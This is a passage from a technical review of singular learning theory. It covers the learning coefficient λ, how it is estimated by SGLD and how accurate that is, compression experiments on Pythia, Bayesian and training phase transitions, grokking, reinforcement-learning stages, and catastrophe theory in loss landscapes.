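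The theory also assumes that the examples are independent, but successive words in a text are not. Urdshals and colleagues call this a severe weakness for language. To address it, they treat each chunk of text the length of the model's context window as one example. This is reasonable for the first phase of training, but they say the framework does not yet explain what fine-tuning or reinforcement learning adds.

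Finally, the formula describes a Bayesian posterior with large n. SGD follows gradients to a single point rather than sampling from a posterior. Lau and colleagues suspect that λ also influences what SGD finds, but the proofs cover only Bayesian learning.

### Exact values and bounds

Mathematicians have exact values of λ for only a few kinds of network. The most useful are deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices in turn without any nonlinearity. Aoyagi published a formula for them in 2024. If a network has ten square matrices of width 1,000 and the correct linear map has full rank, the formula gives λ = 500,000, which is half the number of entries in the product of the matrices. A regular model with the same number of weights, ten million, would have λ = 5,000,000.

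Kurumadani gives an upper bound on λ for networks with one hidden layer and an analytic activation. Suppose such a network has one input, 100 tanh neurons, one output and no biases, and the correct output is always 0. The network computes the sum of aᵢ tanh(bᵢx). In its Taylor series, the coefficient of x is Σaᵢbᵢ, the coefficient of x³ is a multiple of Σaᵢbᵢ³, and so on through the odd powers. All these coefficients must be 0 for the network to be correct, but when the weights are near zero, the coefficients of higher powers are already tiny.

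Kurumadani turns this into a counting rule. The coefficients count as 1, 3, 5 and so on, according to the power of b in them, and their total can't exceed the number of input weights, which is 100. Exactly ten coefficients fit, because 1 + 3 + … + 19 = 100. Each one contributes 1/2, so λ at the point where all weights are zero is at most 5. A regular model with the same 200 weights would have λ = 100. With a single input the bound agrees with exact values from earlier work, but with two or more inputs it can be higher than the true value.

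Graziani proves that λ is not always low where the set of functions a network can compute has a singular point, such as a crossing or a cusp. For example, a model with one weight w can be represented as a point that moves along a curve as w increases. If the curve crosses itself, the point passes through the crossing at two separate values of w. Around each value, the squared distance from the crossing grows quadratically, so λ = 1/2, the same as anywhere else on the curve. At a cusp, such as (w², w³) at w = 0, the point slows to a halt, so the squared distance grows like w⁴ and λ = 1/4.

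Graziani's theorem covers networks with polynomial activations, away from settings in which part of the network has degenerated. Let k be the number of weights minus the number of dimensions of continuous symmetry. If the derivative of the map from weights to functions has rank k at every setting of the weights that computes a given function, then λ = k/2 and m = 1, even if the function lies at a crossing. If the rank drops to r at one of those settings, λ is at most (k + r)/4. For the cusp, k = 1 and r = 0, so the bound is exactly 1/4. In one network with k = 8, the derivative has full rank at every setting that computes a particular singular function, so λ is 4, the ordinary value. Degeneracy in how the weights produce the function lowers λ, but a crossing in the set of functions is not enough to lower it.

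### Estimating λ by sampling

For most trained networks there is no formula, so λ has to come from measurement. Lau and colleagues use a relation between λ and the average loss of randomly sampled weights. Let K(w) be the excess loss, and suppose a sampler draws weights near w* with probability proportional to exp(−tK(w)). By the same reasoning as before, the normalising constant behaves like t^(−λ) (log t)^(m−1). Differentiating minus its logarithm with respect to t gives the average excess loss:

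average of K ≈ λ/t − (m − 1)/(t log t).

Multiplying the average of K over the samples by t therefore gives a number that tends to λ as t grows. When K = w², the samples have a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/(2t), so the average of K is 1/(2t) and the product is exactly 1/2.

The practical procedure sets t = nβ and runs as follows.

1. Start at the trained weights w* and record the loss Lₙ(w*).
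2. Take many steps of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is SGD with added noise:
   w ← w + (h/2)[−nβ∇L(w) + γ(w* − w)] + noise.
   The gradient comes from a small batch, h is the step size, and the noise on each weight is Gaussian with variance h.
3. Discard the early steps, until the loss has stopped rising.
4. Average the loss over the remaining steps, subtract Lₙ(w*), and multiply by nβ.

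A larger inverse temperature β confines the samples more strongly to low loss. The theoretically recommended value is β = 1/log n. A localisation term with strength γ pulls the weights back towards w*, replacing the ball in the definition. If γ is too small, the sampler can move to a different solution. If it is too large, the pull alone determines where the samples go.

A single direction with curvature κ, where the loss is ½κx², shows how the two settings interact. With the spring included, the samples have variance 1/(nβκ + γ), and the direction contributes

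½ · nβκ/(nβκ + γ)

to the estimate. This is close to the correct 1/2 only when κ is much larger than γ/(nβ). Directions with much lower curvature add almost nothing, whether or not they are truly flat. The estimate is therefore a count of the directions that are stiff at a chosen resolution, and β and γ set that resolution.

### How accurate are the estimates?

Estimates for deep linear networks can be checked directly because Aoyagi's formula gives the exact values. Lau and colleagues did this for 545 random networks with about a thousand to 100 million weights. Their estimates followed the exact values over the whole range, and did so again when they started from a minimum that SGD had found.

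Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out a flaw in that check. Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest λ among all the best solutions, but a randomly chosen solution may have a larger one. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore constructed solutions whose λ they could calculate exactly, some the most degenerate in their network and others more typical. They used these solutions to compare five sampling algorithms, on networks of up to 100 million weights for the most degenerate solutions and about 10,000 for the typical ones.

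Plain SGLD did poorly. At step sizes where its average error was close to zero, a significant fraction of its runs diverged. In the small networks, where Hitchcock and Hoogland could test both typical and degenerate solutions, SGLD was accurate at the typical ones, but its estimates were too low at the most degenerate ones. The best method was SGLD with RMSProp, which adjusts the step for each weight according to the recent size of that weight's gradients. It was accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and when the step was too large, its estimates were far above d/2, which made the failure easy to notice. But at typical solutions its estimates were systematically too high.

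No theorem explains why this use of SGLD works. The standard convergence proofs for SGLD generally require a gradient that grows no faster than linearly with distance. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows faster than linearly whenever N is at least 2. Deep linear networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy. Their λ is always half the difference between the number of parameters and the dimension of the nearby set of minima, which isn't true for a loss like x⁴. Success on this benchmark is therefore little evidence that the method works for minima of that kind.

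The estimate can converge slowly to λ even with a perfect sampler. In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) calculates that for the loss u²v², where λ is 1/2 and m is 2, the estimator should give about 0.43 at t = 10,000 with a fairly loose spring. The shortfall comes from the (m − 1)/log t term, so it shrinks only logarithmically as t grows. By Cai's formula, t would have to exceed 10⁴⁰ to bring the shortfall below 0.01.

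Cai mainly studies a different estimator, t² times the variance of the loss over the samples. It also tends to λ but doesn't need Lₙ(w*), which is a misleading baseline in the middle of training. Where the loss still slopes, the sampler drifts toward lower loss, so the usual estimate can be negative. In five small ReLU networks that Cai trained to classify handwritten digits, the usual estimate averaged about −3,200 after the first pass through the data.

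The variance is inflated by batch noise, the fluctuation in the loss from one small batch to the next. In a test with the loss u², where the answer should be near 0.5, this noise raised the result to 6.8. Cai corrects for it by evaluating the same weights on several batches, measuring the noise and subtracting it, which lowered the result to 0.58. In the digit classifiers, noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected value after 40 passes. Between passes 40 and 100, the uncorrected value fell from 801 to 559, while the corrected one rose from 180 to 228. The correction does not apply to the usual estimator based on the average loss, and the corrected values still depend on the strength of the spring.

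For networks whose exact λ is unknown, researchers mostly rely on comparing estimates made with the same settings. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with a lower estimated λ and better test accuracy, even though most runs reached a training loss of about zero. A good measure of complexity should show this pattern, but the pattern doesn't establish that the estimates are accurate.

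### Does λ predict tolerance to compression?

If λ measures freedom, networks with a low λ should survive more damage to their weights. Urdshals and colleagues tested this with compression. Their argument starts with quantisation, which means rounding every weight to a grid. A grid with spacing h divides the weight space into cells of volume h^d. If a cell may have no more volume than V(ε), then h^d is about ε^λ, and each weight needs about

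(λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

bits. A larger λ should thus require a finer grid.

They present this argument as informal, and it overlooks that a cell can have a small enough volume without fitting inside the permitted set. At (1, 1) in the two-weight network, λ/d is 1/4, so for ε = 10⁻⁴ the argument allows a spacing of 0.1. Rounding both weights up by half of that gives a loss of about 0.01, which is about 100 times the permitted loss. The cell doesn't fit because it is square and the permitted set is long and thin. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether λ predicts the effect of ordinary rounding.

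The experiments used Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, all trained on the same text in the same order. For saved versions of each model between training steps 2,000 and 90,000, Urdshals and colleagues estimated λ and found the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. This limit is loose, because a 0.5 increase in loss multiplies perplexity by about 1.65, whereas the theory describes what happens as ε approaches zero.

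Within each model, versions with a higher estimated λ needed finer grids. Straight lines fitted this relation with an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect fit, but the fits include only selected ranges of training steps. The paper also describes the fitted quantity as the number of grid levels in one place and as bits in another, and the theory predicts a straight line only for bits.

The estimates of λ are doubtful for models with millions to billions of weights. They come out in the hundreds, which Urdshals and colleagues call unrealistic. The recommended β did not give stable results, so they used nβ = 30 and γ = 300, with chains of only 100 or 200 steps. By the formula for a single direction, a direction with a curvature of 10 would then contribute 1/4 instead of 1/2, and directions with smaller curvatures would contribute less. In the linear networks with a million examples,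 where nβ was about 72,000 and γ was 1, a direction's contribution fell to 1/4 only at a curvature of about 0.000014. The Pythia estimates may still rank versions of one model correctly, but they can't be used as values of λ.

Other kinds of damage gave weaker results:

- **Factorisation**, which replaces a matrix by a product of smaller ones, mostly followed the prediction, though the relation levelled off late in training for the largest model.
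- **Noise in proportion to each weight** also mostly followed it: models with a higher estimated λ tolerated less.
- **Noise of the same size on every weight** gave no such simple pattern, probably because the weights change in size during training.
- **Pruning** provided no test. Urdshals and colleagues removed attention heads at random and retrained for 1,000 steps, but the resulting loss curves were so irregular that they did not compare them with λ.

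A more basic problem is that the estimated λ and the required grid both rise during training. Plotting the grid against the training step gives curves much like those against λ, so the experiment can't separate the effect of λ from that of anything else that grows during training. Models trained equally long at different learning rates, like the ResNets of Lau and colleagues, would be a better test, but the study includes none.

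## When does learning switch from one solution to another?

In the Pythia models, the estimated λ rose during training. The free energy formula explains a similar pattern in Bayesian learning, with the number of examples in place of training time. With few examples, most of the posterior probability is on a simple solution that fits moderately well. As the number of examples grows, the probability shifts to solutions that fit better but need more precisely set parameters.

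### The critical sample size

Compare two regions of weight space. Region A contains a simple solution with loss L_A and learning coefficient λ_A. Region B contains a solution with a lower loss L_B and a higher coefficient λ_B. Without the smaller terms, their free energies differ by

F_A − F_B ≈ n(L_A − L_B) − (λ_B − λ_A) log n.

While this difference is negative, A has more posterior weight. Since n grows faster than log n, B has more once n is large enough. The two regions change places when

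n / log n = (λ_B − λ_A) / (L_A − L_B).

This switch is a Bayesian phase transition. If B has a lower loss and a lower λ, both terms favour B, so no switch occurs.

### Pentagons and hexagons

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested the formula on a network with only 18 weights. Superposition means storing more features than a layer has dimensions. This network compresses six inputs into two hidden values and then reconstructs them:

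f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

W has two rows and six columns, and b has six entries. In each example, one input has a random value between 0 and 1 and the other five are zero. Each column of W represents one input and can be drawn as an arrow in the plane.

Two of the network's critical points are a regular pentagon, which leaves out the sixth input, and a regular hexagon, which represents all six. The hexagon has a lower loss (0.04819 compared with 0.06874) but a higher λ (8.5 compared with 7). At both points, λ is half the number of stiff directions. At the hexagon, the only direction that isn't stiff is rotating all the arrows together, which leaves 17. At the pentagon, the sixth arrow and its bias (three weights in all) can also move a little without affecting the output, which leaves 14.

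The loss gap is 0.02055 and the gap in λ is 1.5, so n / log n must reach 73, which happens at about n = 445. Chen and colleagues also include one of the constants that the formula leaves out. Their prior is a Gaussian with variance 1 on each weight, which adds half the squared length of the weight vector to the free energy. This term is 3.62 for the pentagon and 6.38 for the hexagon, and including it raises the predicted switch to n = 601.

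To check the prediction, they sampled weights from the posterior, using ten datasets for each n, and sorted the samples by shape. The most common shape changed from the pentagon to the hexagon between n = 600 and n = 700. A third shape, a pentagon with a positive sixth bias, has the same λ as the hexagon but a higher loss (0.06180), so it should never dominate according to the formula. It remained a small minority of the samples around the switch.

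The match between 601 and the observed range is less impressive than it looks. The model gives each example a probability proportional to exp(−½ × squared error), so the loss in the free energy formula should be half the squared error. The printed losses are full squared errors. Halving the gap moves the prediction:

| Loss gap | Predicted switch without the prior term | With the prior term |
|---|---|---|
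| 0.02055, as printed | 445 | 601 |
| 0.01028, with the factor of ½ | 1,010 | 1,317 |

If the sampler used the stated probabilities, the corrected prediction is about twice the observed value. If it also used the full squared error, 601 is the right figure to compare.

The remaining constants are large enough to matter in either case. A stiff direction with curvature κ multiplies a region's posterior weight by about √(2π/(nκ)). The hexagon has three more of these directions than the pentagon, and their factors of √(2π) alone lower its free energy by 2.76, which cancels the 2.75 from the prior. The curvatures and the extent of the pentagon's free directions also contribute. For the corrected formula to give a switch at n = 650, all the constants together would have to lower the hexagon's free energy by about 3.0 relative to the pentagon's. The experiment therefore confirms that the switch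 happens in the expected direction, but it only weakly tests the formula's prediction of the n at which it happens.

The switch is also gradual in a network this small. The version that predicts 601 gives even odds at n = 601 and odds of about six to one in favour of the hexagon at n = 700. Below n = 400, many samples were hard to classify. At n = 4,000, the sampling chains rarely moved between shapes, so how often each shape appeared depended mostly on where the chains had started.

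### From sample size to training time

Chen and colleagues also trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples, starting near four-armed shapes. About a quarter of 30 runs showed dynamical transitions, in which the loss stayed level for a while and then dropped quickly as the arrows rearranged. The level stretches corresponded to critical points of the same family as the pentagon and hexagon. In one transition, a four-armed shape became a pentagon and the loss fell from 0.104 to 0.069. The estimated λ jumped at each drop, so plotting the loss and λ against time gives "opposing staircases", with the loss descending and λ ascending.

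This led to the *Bayesian antecedent hypothesis*, which holds that whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior also switches between them at some sample size. Chen and colleagues judged that most of the transitions they observed fit the hypothesis, but that two were inconclusive because the predicted switch came at a very small sample size.

A switch in the posterior doesn't always have a matching switch in SGD training. The clearest switch in the posterior was from the pentagon to the hexagon, but SGD never made that move in the experiments. With 1,000 examples, most of the posterior weight was already on the hexagon, so SGD runs that ended at a pentagon had stopped at a solution with little posterior weight.

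The hypothesis is also easy to satisfy. Since n / log n can take any value above 2.72, a switch exists whenever the rise in λ is more than 2.72 times the fall in loss. In this network the rise was typically more than 50 times the fall, so the hypothesis mostly requires λ to rise whenever the loss falls. It does not predict when a transition will happen during training, because n stays at 1,000 throughout.

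### Stages in two transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for similar changes in two larger networks. One was a language model with about 3 million weights. The other had about 50,000 weights and learned to do regression from context. Each sequence contained pairs (x, y) generated by a new linear rule with some noise, and the network had to infer the rule from earlier pairs to predict the next y.

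They estimated the LLC throughout training and marked a boundary wherever its curve levelled off. They then looked for changes in the network between the boundaries:

| Network | Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one alone |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Uses word order and learns common short phrases |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Forms attention heads that look at the previous token |
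| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads, which continue patterns that appeared earlier in the text |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Always predicts about zero, the best guess without context |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Infers the rule from context |
| Regression | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | Becomes less reliable on unusually large inputs |

Both networks also had a final stage in which Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change. Training with other random seeds gave similar stages. In the regression network, statistics of the Hessian did not clearly show the boundaries between stages.

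However, the estimated LLC fell in the language model's third stage and in the two regression stages after step 40,000. In those regression stages, many weights in the layers that rescale hidden values went to zero, which made the output insensitive to many other weights. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that this explains part of the fall in those stages, but they have no clear explanation for the fall in the language model.

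The antecedent hypothesis has difficulty explaining these stages. The regression network kept improving on typical sequences while its LLC fell, so both main terms of the free energy favoured the later solution at every sample size. Unless the constants favoured the earlier one, the posterior would never have switched between them. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that existing theories of how networks develop don't account for such stages. They also present the link between the LLC and the network's abilities as a correlation and have yet to test whether changes in one cause changes in the other.

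### Grokking, when both solutions fit the data

In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but does well on new ones only much later. The early and late solutions both have a training loss near zero, so the first term in the free energy difference is nearly zero. If the constants are equal, the ratio of the two solutions' posterior weights is then about n raised to the difference in λ. With 1,000 examples, a solution whose λ is lower by 5 has about 10¹⁵ times the posterior weight of the other.

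*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) applies this reasoning to networks that learn addition modulo a prime p. The networks have one hidden layer of K neurons that each square their input. The training set stays the same size throughout, so a Bayesian transition in n can't explain the delay. Cullen and colleagues therefore use λ only to rank the solutions, and attribute the timing to the dynamics of SGD.

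Cullen and colleagues trained 100 networks with p = 53 and K = 1,024. The estimated LLC rose to a peak and then declined, while accuracy on new examples climbed sharply and training accuracy hardly changed. The trace of the Hessian followed the same course until the networks had generalised, then began to rise while the LLC kept falling. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the networks had reached a simpler solution, with fewer constrained directions but a loss that curved more sharply along them.

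They also derive formulas for λ, but these don't show that the generalising solution is simpler. For the memorising solution, λ lies between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2, or about 2,800 to 27,000 in this network. For a typical generalising solution, it is K(3p − 1)/2, or about 81,000. These values aren't directly comparable, because the memorising range counts only the output weights, with the hidden layer held fixed. The generalising value would be lower if the trained network effectively used fewer distinct neurons, but it would fall below the upper limit for memorising only if the network used fewer than about 344 of its 1,024. The evidence that λ falls during grokking therefore comes from the sampled estimates.

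### Learning from rewards

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extend the free energy formula to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. They replace the loss with the regret, which is the best achievable average return minus the network's own. They define a posterior proportional to the prior times exp(−n × estimated regret), where n is the number of recorded episodes, and prove that its free energy has the same two leading terms as the original formula.

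The proof requires that no episode can earn more than the best average return from its starting position. This is true in a deterministic environment if the network can represent an optimal policy. In a random environment, a lucky episode can earn more. For a local minimum that is not global, such as a suboptimal policy where training pauses, the formula also requires a condition on the variance.

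Their experiment used a simulated mouse searching for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In some episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. With settings that often produced two transitions, the mouse moved up or left at random in the first phase of training. In the second phase, it headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if a shortest path allowed it. In the third, it went straight to the cheese. Over 25 runs, the estimated LLC averaged 28, 126 and 329 in these phases, and the regret fell at each transition.

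With other settings, some runs went directly from the first behaviour to the third. The LLC also fell gradually late in the third phase, even though the policy barely changed. As in the regression transformer, λ can fall without a matching step in the loss.

A mouse whose training stopped in the second phase would behave like the agent that learned to move right instead of seeking the coin. Elliott and colleagues argue that more training may not correct such behaviour if the simpler policy has more posterior weight. For that, its λ must be lower than the other policy's by more than n / log n times its extra regret. By their average estimates, the corner policy would still be favoured after a million episodes only if its regret were less than about 0.003 (reaching the cheese immediately earns a return of 1). That threshold is rough because the LLC estimates depend on the sampling settings.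 Elliott and colleagues also leave open how their posterior relates to what SGD finds.

### Why gradient descent is not Bayesian sampling

In Bayesian inference, a distant solution can gain posterior probability even if no path along which the loss falls leads to it, but gradient descent has to follow such a path. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), which presents singular learning theory as a useful guide to training, acknowledges that SGD may not find the weights most probable under the posterior.

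One argument for treating SGD as a sampler assumes that its noise is Gaussian and equally strong in every direction and at every setting of the weights. SGD would then approximate Langevin dynamics, which samples from a posterior in the long run. The argument also assumes that the loss has no degenerate directions. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* that real SGD noise varies with both the direction and the weights.

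In the two-weight network, the gradient is zero on every example when ab = c, so SGD stops there. A Langevin sampler would keep moving along the curve of solutions, and the posterior covers both branches. Corlouer and colleagues find the same contrast in deep linear networks, under simplifying assumptions about how the layers line up. When the labels are exact, the strength of each learned pattern settles at a single value. Random errors in the labels keep SGD's updates noisy, and the strengths then approximately follow the kind of distribution that Langevin dynamics would produce.

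Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) report a more favourable result in *Almost Bayesian*. They model the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material and conclude that it locally approximates a tempered posterior (one in which the data count for more or less than usual), adjusted for which weights SGD can reach. This could help justify using λ to describe the region around a trained network. It gives less support to predictions about switches between distant solutions, where the weights SGD can reach may determine the outcome.

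### The staircase without Bayes

Training often pauses near saddles, where the LLC is undefined. At the origin of the two-weight network with c = 1, the loss is 1. Points with a and b both positive or both negative have a lower loss, and they fill half of every small disc around the origin. Within such a disc, the volume of weights with loss below 1 + ε therefore tends to half the disc's area as ε goes to zero, but the definition of λ requires that volume to tend to zero. The estimator still returns a number at a saddle, but no theorem establishes what it measures.

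Levine poses finding a suitable replacement as an open problem. One candidate measures how fast the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the saddle's loss, above or below, shrinks with ε. At the origin, these are the weights with |ab| below roughly ε/2, which cover an area proportional to ε log(1/ε), so the exponent is 1. At the final solution, the exponent is 1/2. The candidate therefore falls as the loss falls, whereas the staircase picture requires it to rise.

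It has a more general problem in larger networks. Near any saddle, a surface of weights with exactly the saddle's loss separates higher losses from lower ones. This surface has one dimension fewer than the full space, so the volume within ε of that loss shrinks no faster than in proportion to ε. The exponent therefore can't exceed 1 at any saddle, however much the network has learned, whereas λ is 500,000 at the best solution of the ten-layer linear network described earlier.

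Deep linear networks also show that training can produce a staircase without any posterior. Take a network with two weight matrices, small initial weights and suitably scaled inputs. The correct linear map can be divided into independent patterns, each with a strength s (a singular value of the map). If the layers start out balanced and lined up with these patterns, the learned strength u of each one obeys

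du/dt = 2u(s − u).

The learned value of a pattern of strength s starts at a small u₀ and reaches half its final value after a time (1/(2s)) log(s/u₀ − 1). With u₀ = 0.0001, patterns of strength 2, 1 and 0.5 take 2.5, 4.6 and 8.5 units of time. Between these moments the loss is nearly level, because the weights are passing close to a saddle where the network has learned only the stronger patterns.

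*Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) shows that, under its assumptions, the loss of a network with ten outputs has 1,024 critical values, of which 1,023 belong to saddles and one to the minima. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) found that, in the smallest network with two patterns of different strength, one or more negative Hessian eigenvalues became positive as the network learned each pattern. Corlouer and colleagues found that SGD noise makes each pattern take longer to learn but doesn't change the order in which the network learns them.

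Gradient descent and Bayesian inference can therefore learn patterns in the same order for different reasons. Learning a pattern of strength s lowers half the squared error by s²/2. If the free energy formula applied at these saddles and the gap in λ were the same for every pattern, halving s would quadruple the critical value of n / log n. In gradient descent, halving s only roughly doubles the waiting time. Measuring how the delay depends on s, as well as the order of learning, could distinguish the two explanations.

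### What would connect the two accounts

*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) partly explains this switching by studying how noise moves weights among solutions that already have zero loss. For example, the minima of the loss a⁴b² are the line b = 0, where λ is 1/2, and the line a = 0, where λ is 1/4. Suppose the weights start on the line b = 0 and the noise is weak compared with the gradient. At a given a, the noise spreads b over a width proportional to 1/a², so the valley of low loss widens as a approaches zero. The weights are more likely to be where the valley is wide, which has the same effect as a pull of strength 2/a towards a = 0. Once they reach the line a = 0, they stay on it, and λ has fallen from 1/2 to 1/4 without any lasting change in the loss.

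Larsson proves results for general analytic losses that suggest the same kind of movement, towards solutions with lower λ or, where λ is equal, higher multiplicity. This might help explain why the LLC falls late in grokking and in the mouse's third phase. The proof does not show that the whole random path converges to the predicted one, or how the path continues after moving from one set of solutions to another. It also assumes noise of equal strength in every direction, whereas SGD's noise disappears at an exact fit, and it excludes networks with non-analytic activations.

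A theory of training would also have to explain how the loss drops from one level to the next. Larsson's result applies only among weights with the same loss, so it doesn't explain how a network leaves a plateau. That explanation still needs a measure of degeneracy that works at saddles and a proof that degeneracy affects how long SGD stays near them.

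## When does a small change in the loss create or destroy a solution?

In the switches described so far, both solutions existed throughout. Changing the loss can also create or destroy solutions, although most small changes only move existing ones slightly.

Suppose w* is a minimum of L whose Hessian H has no zero eigenvalues, and the loss changes to L + εP, where P is another smooth function and ε is small. The implicit function theorem guarantees that the new loss has exactly one critical point near w*, at about

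w* − εH⁻¹∇P(w*).

The eigenvalues of the Hessian change only slightly, so they stay positive and the critical point is still a minimum. For example, adding εx to the loss ½κx² moves the minimum from 0 to −ε/κ. The minimum moves further when the curvature κ is lower, but it can't vanish or split.

The theorem does not apply when κ is zero. For example, the function x⁴/4 has one minimum, at 0, but subtracting εx²/2 for any ε > 0 splits it into two minima at ±√ε with a maximum between them. Unless critical points go to infinity, they can appear, vanish or split only where the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue.

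### Catastrophe theory

The French mathematician René Thom classified these events in a 1972 book. Zeeman's 1976 Scientific American article *Catastrophe Theory* brought the work to a wide audience. The theory separates state variables, which settle at a minimum of some function, from control parameters, which someone sets from outside. In a network, the weights are state variables, and the strength of weight decay or the mixture of training data can be a control parameter.

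A network has far too many state variables to draw, but most of them don't matter near a degenerate point. According to a result called the splitting lemma, smooth new coordinates separate the function into a sum of positive and negative squares, one for each nonzero eigenvalue, and a remainder that depends only on the flat directions. One finds the remainder by letting the other variables adjust to each position along the flat directions. Take the function

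y² + 2x²y + x⁴ + x⁶ = (y + x²)² + x⁶.

At the origin, the function has zero second-order curvature in x but curves steeply in y, the stiff variable. With y fixed at 0, the function grows like x⁴, but with y set to its best value for each x, −x², it grows only like x⁶. Holding the stiff variable fixed therefore gives the wrong growth rate in x.

A degenerate function can change in infinitely many ways, but smooth changes of coordinates make most of them equivalent. For x⁴, shifting x cancels any small x³ term, and higher powers don't affect the shape near 0. Every small perturbation of x⁴ is therefore equivalent to x⁴ + ux² + vx for some u and v, up to a constant. Mathematicians call this family the universal unfolding of x⁴, and the number of added terms, here two, is the codimension. For xᴺ the codimension is N − 2.

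Thom's theorem, as Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Thom catastrophes* states it, concerns families with four control parameters. A generic family of this kind is stable, and near each degenerate critical point it behaves like one of seven standard families, up to sign and a change of variables. "Generic" means that the exceptions are so special that an arbitrarily small change removes them. "Stable" refers to structural stability, so every sufficiently small change to the whole family leaves its qualitative form the same. The seven are:

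| Name | Controls needed | Flat directions | Function at the degenerate point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | 1 | 1 | x³ |
| Cusp | 2 | 1 | x⁴ |
| Swallowtail | 3 | 1 | x⁵ |
| Butterfly | 4 | 1 | x⁶ |
| Hyperbolic umbilic | 3 | 2 | x³ + y³ |
| Elliptic umbilic | 3 | 2 | x³ − xy² |
| Parabolic umbilic | 4 | 2 | x²y + y⁴ |

No entry has three flat directions. For k directions to be flat at once, a k × k block of the Hessian must be zero. This block has k(k + 1)/2 independent components, and in a generic family, setting each one to zero takes one control. Two flat directions therefore need at least three controls, and three need at least six.

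The solution that gradient descent reaches depends partly on the borders between basins, so Zeeman went too far in concluding that a catastrophe must describe every abrupt effect of a continuously changing cause. *Associative Memory and Generative Diffusion in the Zero-noise Limit* (Hess and Morris, 2025) reviews what can happen to the paths of descent when a single control varies. The two generic events are the fold and the heteroclinic flip. In a flip, the path running down from a saddle switches from one minimum to another, and at the moment of the switch it runs into a second saddle. No critical point appears, vanishes or becomes degenerate, yet some starting points now lead to a different solution. With two controls there are eleven possibilities, and the cusp is the only new one that comes from a more degenerate critical point.

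### The fold and the cusp

The standard form of the fold is

f(x) = x³/3 − ax.

The function x³/3 − ax has derivative x² − a. For positive a, it has a minimum at √a and a maximum at −√a. These meet at 0 when a = 0, and neither exists for negative a. In a network, the maximum becomes a saddle because the loss curves upwards in the other directions.

As a falls toward zero, where the minimum vanishes, the minimum's curvature, 2√a, and the height of the barrier beside it, (4/3)a^(3/2), both shrink to zero. At a = 0.01, the curvature is 0.2 and the barrier height is only 0.0013. The minimum also moves faster as a falls, at a rate of 1/(2√a).

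Gradient descent can spend a long time near where a minimum used to be. At a = −0.0001 there is no critical point left, but continuous gradient descent takes about π/√0.0001, or 314 units of time, to pass through the region. Someone who stops training sooner could easily mistake this region for a solution.

The cusp has two controls, a and b:

V(x) = x⁴/4 + ax²/2 + bx.

Critical points satisfy x³ + ax + b = 0. They are degenerate when 3x² + a = 0 as well, which gives a = −3x² and b = 2x³. Eliminating x leaves

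4a³ + 27b² = 0.

This curve consists of two fold lines that meet in a point at a = b = 0. Between the lines, where 4a³ + 27b² is negative, V has two minima with a maximum between them. Everywhere else it has one minimum.

If b is exactly 0, lowering a through 0 splits the minimum into two, at ±√(−a), in a pitchfork bifurcation. Any tilt (nonzero b) prevents this split, as the American Mathematical Society's *The Catastrophe Machine* (2000) illustrates. With b = 0.01, the original minimum moves smoothly to the left as a falls. At a ≈ −0.088, a second minimum appears to the right, in a fold, and the original is unaffected.

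Training also slows down at the cusp point. Continuous gradient descent from x = 1 to x = 0.01 takes 4.6 units of time when the loss is x²/2, and about 5,000 when it is x⁴/4, as at the cusp point.

### Hysteresis

When a = −3, the fold lines are at b = −2 and b = 2. If b starts at −3, where the only minimum has a positive x, the state follows that minimum as b rises. At b = 2 the minimum disappears at x = 1, and the state falls to the left-hand minimum at x = −2. If b is then lowered, the state stays in the left-hand minimum until that one disappears at b = −2, and then jumps to x = 2. Between b = −2 and b = 2, the state therefore depends on earlier values of b, which is called hysteresis.

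Zeeman demonstrated the effect with a machine made from a cardboard disc on a pivot and two rubber bands attached near the disc's edge. One band is tied to a fixed point, and the experimenter moves the free end of the other. The disc turns smoothly for most movements but sometimes swings abruptly to the other side. When the experimenter retraces the path, the disc swings back at a different place.

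The argument assumes that the state stays in a minimum until that minimum vanishes. Lecture notes from Harvard call this the delay assumption. Under the alternative, Maxwell's convention, the state always occupies the lowest minimum. The state in the example would then switch at b = 0 in both directions, and there would be no hysteresis. Zeeman gives water as a case where either rule can apply. It normally boils and condenses at the same temperature, as under Maxwell's convention, but with care one can heat the liquid well past its boiling point.

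Gradient descent with small steps follows the delay assumption because it cannot compare its current minimum with a distant one. A Bayesian posterior is closer to Maxwell's convention, with free energy in place of the loss.

### Weight decay with two weights and with three

Weight decay makes a convenient control parameter, because for very small networks one can calculate all the solutions by hand. For the two-weight network with a positive target slope s, the loss with weight decay is

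L(a, b) = (ab − s)² + μ(a² + b²),

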